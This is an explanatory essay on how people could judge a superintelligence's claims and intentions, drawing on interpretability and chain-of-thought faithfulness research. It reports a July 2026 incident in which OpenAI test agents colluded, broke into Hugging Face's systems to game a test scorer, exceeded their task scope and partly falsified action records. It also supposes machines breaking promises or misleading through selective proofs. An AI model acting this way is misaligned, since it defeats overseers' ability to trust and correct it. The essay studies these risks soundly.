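Park worries that institutions will come to depend on systems whose reasoning they can't examine, and wants those systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a machine can check. Park concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Park's examples include military logistics and financial risk, where the doubtful claims are often about what other people will do, and no proof can settle those. The proposal would work best for software and mathematics. Even there, trained people would have to write and read the formal statements, which is why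 Park argues for paying more mathematicians.

### Why the machine offered this result

A sender that can prove only true statements can still mislead people by choosing which ones to prove. Suppose the river machine proves that ten of the valley's flood banks will hold if it releases the water today. The valley has eleven banks, and the one it left out protects Marta's house. She can notice the omission because she can count flood banks, but people might have no idea what a superintelligence had left out.

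OpenAI also selected the 722 manuscripts. It gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too. They would help people judge how reliable the model is, though they wouldn't affect whether any of the theorems were true.

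OpenAI says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics. Information Age suggests that the company may also have wanted to move on from the Navier–Stokes dispute, or to impress investors before its planned stock market launch. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes such results as marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Lean code doesn't show which of these motives mattered most, but people can accept the theorems without knowing.

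These are a company's motives, so they aren't evidence of what the model itself might want. But several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If a superintelligence chose both the questions and the answers, people would have more reason to ask what it was trying to achieve.

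Motive matters more when people act on a result. In November OpenAI published what it said were proofs of faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and analyse signals. These methods could affect how people train AI systems, according to Root.cz. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's model had a purpose of its own in producing the proofs. But a machine that wanted more computing power would have a reason to offer people such a method, and its proof could be flawless. The proof wouldn't show who else would benefit, so people would have to consider that before adopting the method.

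### Promises

Promises are especially hard to make believable, because by the time the machine has to keep one, it may have more power and different reasons to act. Suppose the river machine needs Marta's permission to build a second gate that she can't reach, and promises her hay worth 3 every year in return. Until the new gate is ready, she can jam the old one and cause damage worth 50, so the machine has a good reason to deliver the hay. Afterwards she can't hurt it, and it gains nothing by delivering the hay. She can foresee this when the machine makes the promise, even if it intends to keep it.

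The machine may also want a way to commit itself to telling the truth. When it could say only "low", "middle" or "high", its average loss was about 0.018. If it could commit beforehand to reporting the exact flood level, its loss would fall to 0.0025, because Marta would make fewer mistakes. But once it knew the level, it would be tempted to exaggerate, so it would need a commitment it couldn't undo. A superintelligence might therefore work hard to become believable, though it might prefer to appear committed while remaining able to break its commitment.

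A court can enforce a promise only while it can make the losing side obey. Marta could ask for ten years' hay before the machine starts building, which would help if the machine couldn't take it back. She could also agree to the project in small steps and stop if a payment didn't arrive. That works until the last step, because once the gate is complete, stopping no longer hurts the machine. She would be safest keeping some power that the agreement doesn't remove, but a machine that keeps getting more capable may eventually find a way around that power.

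Formal proof can support some narrow promises. Engineers could prove that a gate's control program never opens the gate while a sensor detects cattle on the field. The guarantee would still hold next year, provided the sensor worked and nobody had replaced the program. But a promise from a superintelligence depends on what the machine will choose to do, and nobody yet knows how to write "it will keep its word" as a statement that a checker could verify for a large neural network. Even a machine that always kept its word might hand the dam over to a successor that had made no promise to Marta.

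## How its intentions could be read

Marta couldn't rely on the machine's promise of hay because she didn't know what it would want once the second gate was ready. It would help her a lot to find out what it was trying to achieve. She could watch what it does, ask it to explain itself, or get engineers to examine its internal states.

### A robot that always turns left

Suppose a robot turns left at every junction. It may want to go left and choose well, want to go right and choose badly, or want nothing and just follow a rule.

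*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same problem arises with any agent. It divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much the agent wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which depends on both.

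| What the robot wants | Value of left | Value of right | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To go left | 1 | 0 | Takes the option it values most | Turns left |
| To go right | −1 | 0 | Takes the option it values least | Turns left |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the values are | Turns left |

We could add as many rows as we liked, because for any goal and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. A robot's goal might be to save every cow in the valley, or to drown them all, and it would still turn left if its planner ignored that goal. The proof is hardly longer than this example.

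Watching the robot for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and even this observer can't work out the goal.

The robot's goal matters if its planner changes. Suppose engineers improve the robot so that it always takes the option it values most. A robot that wanted to go left would keep going left, but one that wanted to go right would turn right at the next junction. Similarly, a machine that treated people well only because it was bad at getting what it wanted would treat them worse as it became more capable.

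### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule of thumb called Occam's razor. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the idea that the robot longs to go right and fails every time, even though that idea seems absurd.

One measure of an explanation's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits an agent's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding the claim that the agent wants nothing makes that program only slightly longer, so this explanation will always be among the simplest, even when it is false.

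Reversing a goal also adds very little complexity to an explanation. If we put a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner in the true explanation, the two signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Marta's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. The claim that she wants nothing adds 10 bits, and a true account of her wishes and biases adds 200. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit makes an explanation half as likely before we look at the evidence. The claim that she wants nothing therefore starts out 2¹⁹⁰ (a 58-digit number) times as likely as the true account. If reversing her wishes adds another 2 bits, the true account is only four times as likely as its exact opposite.

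The true account is long because people's mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wishes would have to include the strength of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the argument. Their results also depend on the programming language, because in a contrived language the true account could be the shortest.

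A superintelligence might have fewer biases than a person, so the true explanation of its behavior could be simpler. But that explanation would then be only about as simple as its rivals, so simplicity wouldn't distinguish it from them.

An observer can't choose between the explanations without assuming something about the agent that can't be learned by watching it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that agents usually pick the options they value more, which would imply that the robot wants to go left. Economists assume something similar when they infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases. The assumption fails when people keep making the same mistake, since a student who repeatedly fails an exam usually doesn't want to fail it.

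People often agree about what their neighbours want, so they must share many of these assumptions. But the assumptions vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Marta has even less reason to think her assumptions about her neighbours hold for the river machine.

A superintelligence is more likely than a person to be good at getting what it wants. If it could have saved Marta's herd with almost no effort in each of the last ten floods and never did, she could reasonably conclude that it cares little about the herd. She would learn less if it had saved the herd every time, because many different goals could lead a capable machine to do that. The superintelligence might also choose its actions to mislead her, if it gained by doing so.

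### What a chain of thought leaves out

Marta could also ask the machine for its reasons. It might lie, or it might answer honestly but be wrong because it didn't know why it had acted.

Many language models write out their working in a chain of thought before they answer, which seems to reveal more than the answer alone. A model reads what it has written before it produces the next word, so it can use the text as a person uses paper for long multiplication. But a great deal of the computation behind each word never appears in the text. The model can settle on an answer early and then write a plausible argument for it.

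Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the reasoning that actually led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually have to test this by looking for inconsistencies, because a model's internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it gives a tidy argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably didn't determine the answer. The paper found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without any attempt to trick the models.

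Another method is to edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after someone spoils a crucial step, it probably wasn't relying on that step.

Researchers can also plant a hint and see whether the model reports using it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice exam questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a sign that the user favoured one of the answers. In the cases where the hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model described its influence. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through rewards for solving problems, did so 59% of the time, compared with only 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

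These rates affect how much we can learn from a model's silence. Suppose that before reading the working, we think there is a 50% chance that a cue decided the answer, and that models never report using a cue they didn't use. If the working doesn't report the cue, the chance falls to 29% for a model that reports 59% of the cues it uses. For a model that reports 7%, it falls only to 48%, so we learn almost nothing from its silence.

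Averages like these can hide large differences between kinds of influence. In *Lie to Me*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that openly reports one kind of influence may almost never mention another, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to read its intentions.

A model can also mention something in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer, which might be all Marta sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in models whose weights are public.

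*Lie to Me* also describes work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can use the text to find out what matters. A chain of thought could be accurate at every step and still omit the one factor Marta needed to know about. For example, the river machine might correctly explain how it calculated the flood level without mentioning that it wanted her field for a channel.

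There is still a good argument for reading chains of thought. If a plan is too complicated for a model to work out without writing anything down, some of the plan has to appear in the text. The argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought became less informative in GPT-6 Astra. A superintelligence might need to write down only plans too complicated for people to follow.

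### Asking a model about a planted thought

A model's report about itself is hard to check if nobody knows the right answer. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a Claude model, then added the pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

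When Lindsey used the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time. But it almost never claimed to notice a concept when he hadn't planted one, so its positive reports were informative.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to use it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for using it.

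This suggests that the model compares the word with traces of what it was representing earlier, rather than just rereading its reply and guessing. But it also shows that someone who could alter those traces could change what the model sincerely reported about its own intentions. Developers have a broader influence, because training changes both how a model acts and how it describes its actions.

### Beliefs and desires inside a network

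Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside an agent could settle some questions that observing its behaviour can't. In their example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet.

She may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could see the procedure she followed. To win money, she would estimate her chances from the cards and call if they were above 50%, whereas to please Bob she would estimate them from his manner and call if they were below 50%.

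In the example, the steps have labels, such as one for Alice's cards and one for Bob's behaviour. The steps in a neural network have no such labels, so even when Lucie's bank let her watch SmartCredit's whole calculation, she couldn't tell what had counted against her.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a useful set of labels would need to include whole propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false, and not just the concepts that interpretability research often identifies. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

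We also need the system's attitude to the proposition. For the river machine, the same proposition could play very different roles:

| Attitude to "Marta's field floods on Thursday" | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| It believes this | Warn her, if it cares about the cattle |
| It wants this | Release more water if the river turns out to be low |
| It supposes this for the sake of argument | Work out what would follow, then drop the idea |

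An engineer who found only the concepts of Marta, the field and a flood couldn't tell these apart.

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" system, which would record an AI's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He presents this as a long-term project, but one where partial progress should be possible. One difficulty is that people and machines can have attitudes that aren't active. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the current pattern of activity, and inactive ones in the weights. A log of the activity could therefore miss a goal the machine hadn't yet had occasion to pursue.

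He connects the project to a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson had asked a similar question but allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Engineers who can inspect every weight in a network are closer to the situation Lewis imagined. They have all the physical facts but still need a theory of what makes one pattern a belief and another a desire. That theory would do the same job as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and the physical facts wouldn't supply it.

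### Thoughts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported some progress on finding concepts, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare language models to people, who are aware of only a small fraction of what their brains do.

MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains the method, which the researchers call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a pattern of activity inside the model affects what it eventually writes, and average the effect over many contexts. If a pattern tends to make the model write about France, the lens labels it "France", even when the model is writing about something else. They call the patterns that the lens can label the J-space.

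Anthropic says that these patterns affect how well the model does certain tasks and that the model can use them flexibly. Once "France" is active, for instance, the model can recall its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities. Most of what a model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

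The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned Lindsey about the work while it was in progress, and the researchers revised it partly in response. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the work with the theory of a "global neuronal workspace" in the human brain. *J-Space*, an explanation by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reproduces a small example on a publicly available model. It adds that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

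The lens could be most useful for reading intentions when a machine has a thought it could express but doesn't. If the river machine were planning a channel while it talked to Marta about a flood, the lens might show "channel". A complicated deception might need the J-space, since Claude lost its more advanced abilities without it.

But the lens finds concepts, so it doesn't answer the questions Chalmers raises. An engineer who saw "channel" wouldn't know whether the machine wanted to dig one, expected someone else to, or was thinking about how to reassure a suspicious farmer.

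Averaging could also hide some concepts. Suppose a pattern makes the word "flood" more likely in half of all conversations and less likely in the other half. The two effects would cancel out in the average, and the lens could miss the pattern even though it affected every conversation.

A model also has representations that it can't put into words. Many are probably as harmless as the processes that get its grammar right, but a habit can work without words too. If training had given a machine a slight tendency to steer people towards depending on it, that tendency might affect thousands of replies without becoming a thought the machine could report. The machine could sincerely deny having the tendency, and its J-space would contain no evidence against the denial.

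Concepts that no word expresses would be even harder to read, because the lens can only label a pattern with the words that pattern makes more likely. It might show "soil" or "wet" for the river machine's concept of the basin's condition, and an engineer could easily mistake that for the whole concept. If the machine had a goal that depended on such a concept, people might see that it was pursuing something but not be able to say what.

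### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

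OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit a particular flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. An observer who saw only the attack might think that they wanted to steal answers or damage the company.

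The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They used AI to look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and these are six of them:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
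| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that it was often hard to tell these motives apart, because an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

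Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers to their tasks without solving them, but they thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed would have had trouble explaining why they went on for days.

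The chains of thought are fairly good evidence of the agents' intentions because the agents don't seem to have written them to mislead anyone. At least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, but METR found no such interest in disguising their reasoning, and suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. Agents openly wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it."

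METR lists serious limits to its evidence. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, and they had no time to check the 100 agents' motives in detail. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, although the falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments.

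METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, which is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports. The agents' interest in Hugging Face also declined after they found little there about the scorer, as we would expect if METR's explanation is right. But many of the agents stopped running at about the same time, which could account for much of the decline.

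A better test would be to run the same agents again and give some of them the scorer's code at the start. If the agents attacked only to learn about the scorer, those with the code should have no reason to attack. METR couldn't run such an experiment with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

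It is much less clear why the agents helped each other. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gain information for the rest, and described this as altruistic. They may have had something like concern for their peers. But a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been following a habit without wanting anything. METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

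One of the investigators also wrote a post about the attack for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This fits METR's main conclusion, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents sacrificed their own tasks, unless they wanted the group to succeed.

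### Whether a machine can intend anything

We naturally describe these agents as wanting and believing things. Cappelen and Dever doubt that familiar AI systems have desires, and say that these systems have states "only analogically like beliefs". They think we may still be able to interpret the systems through their relation to us, since people make them to serve human desires. But that works badly for agents that did something no one at OpenAI wanted.

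A sceptic could add that a network's states may do only part of what a desire does. A man who wants Marta's field empty because he expects a flood will normally stop wanting it when he learns that no flood is coming. He will also weigh the wish against others and remember it tomorrow. A machine might have a state that makes it keep trying to empty the field but doesn't respond to news about the flood. If Marta called that state a desire, she would expect it to behave like a human one, and she might wrongly rely on the machine to stop once it learned that no flood was coming.

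Chalmers thinks we can avoid much of the dispute over whether an AI literally believes or desires anything, which depends on the controversial question of whether it has a mind. It is less controversial that an AI can have goals and a model of the world. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes, and thinks researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories that suit machines.

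We can explain everything the thermostat does by describing its switch, but talk of a goal can be useful when the mechanism is too complicated to follow. If Marta thinks the river machine has the goal of emptying her field, she can predict that it will try something else after she ignores the flood warning. If it then offers to buy the field, and later reports a gas leak there, she has good evidence that it has this goal, whether or not it wants anything in the way she does.
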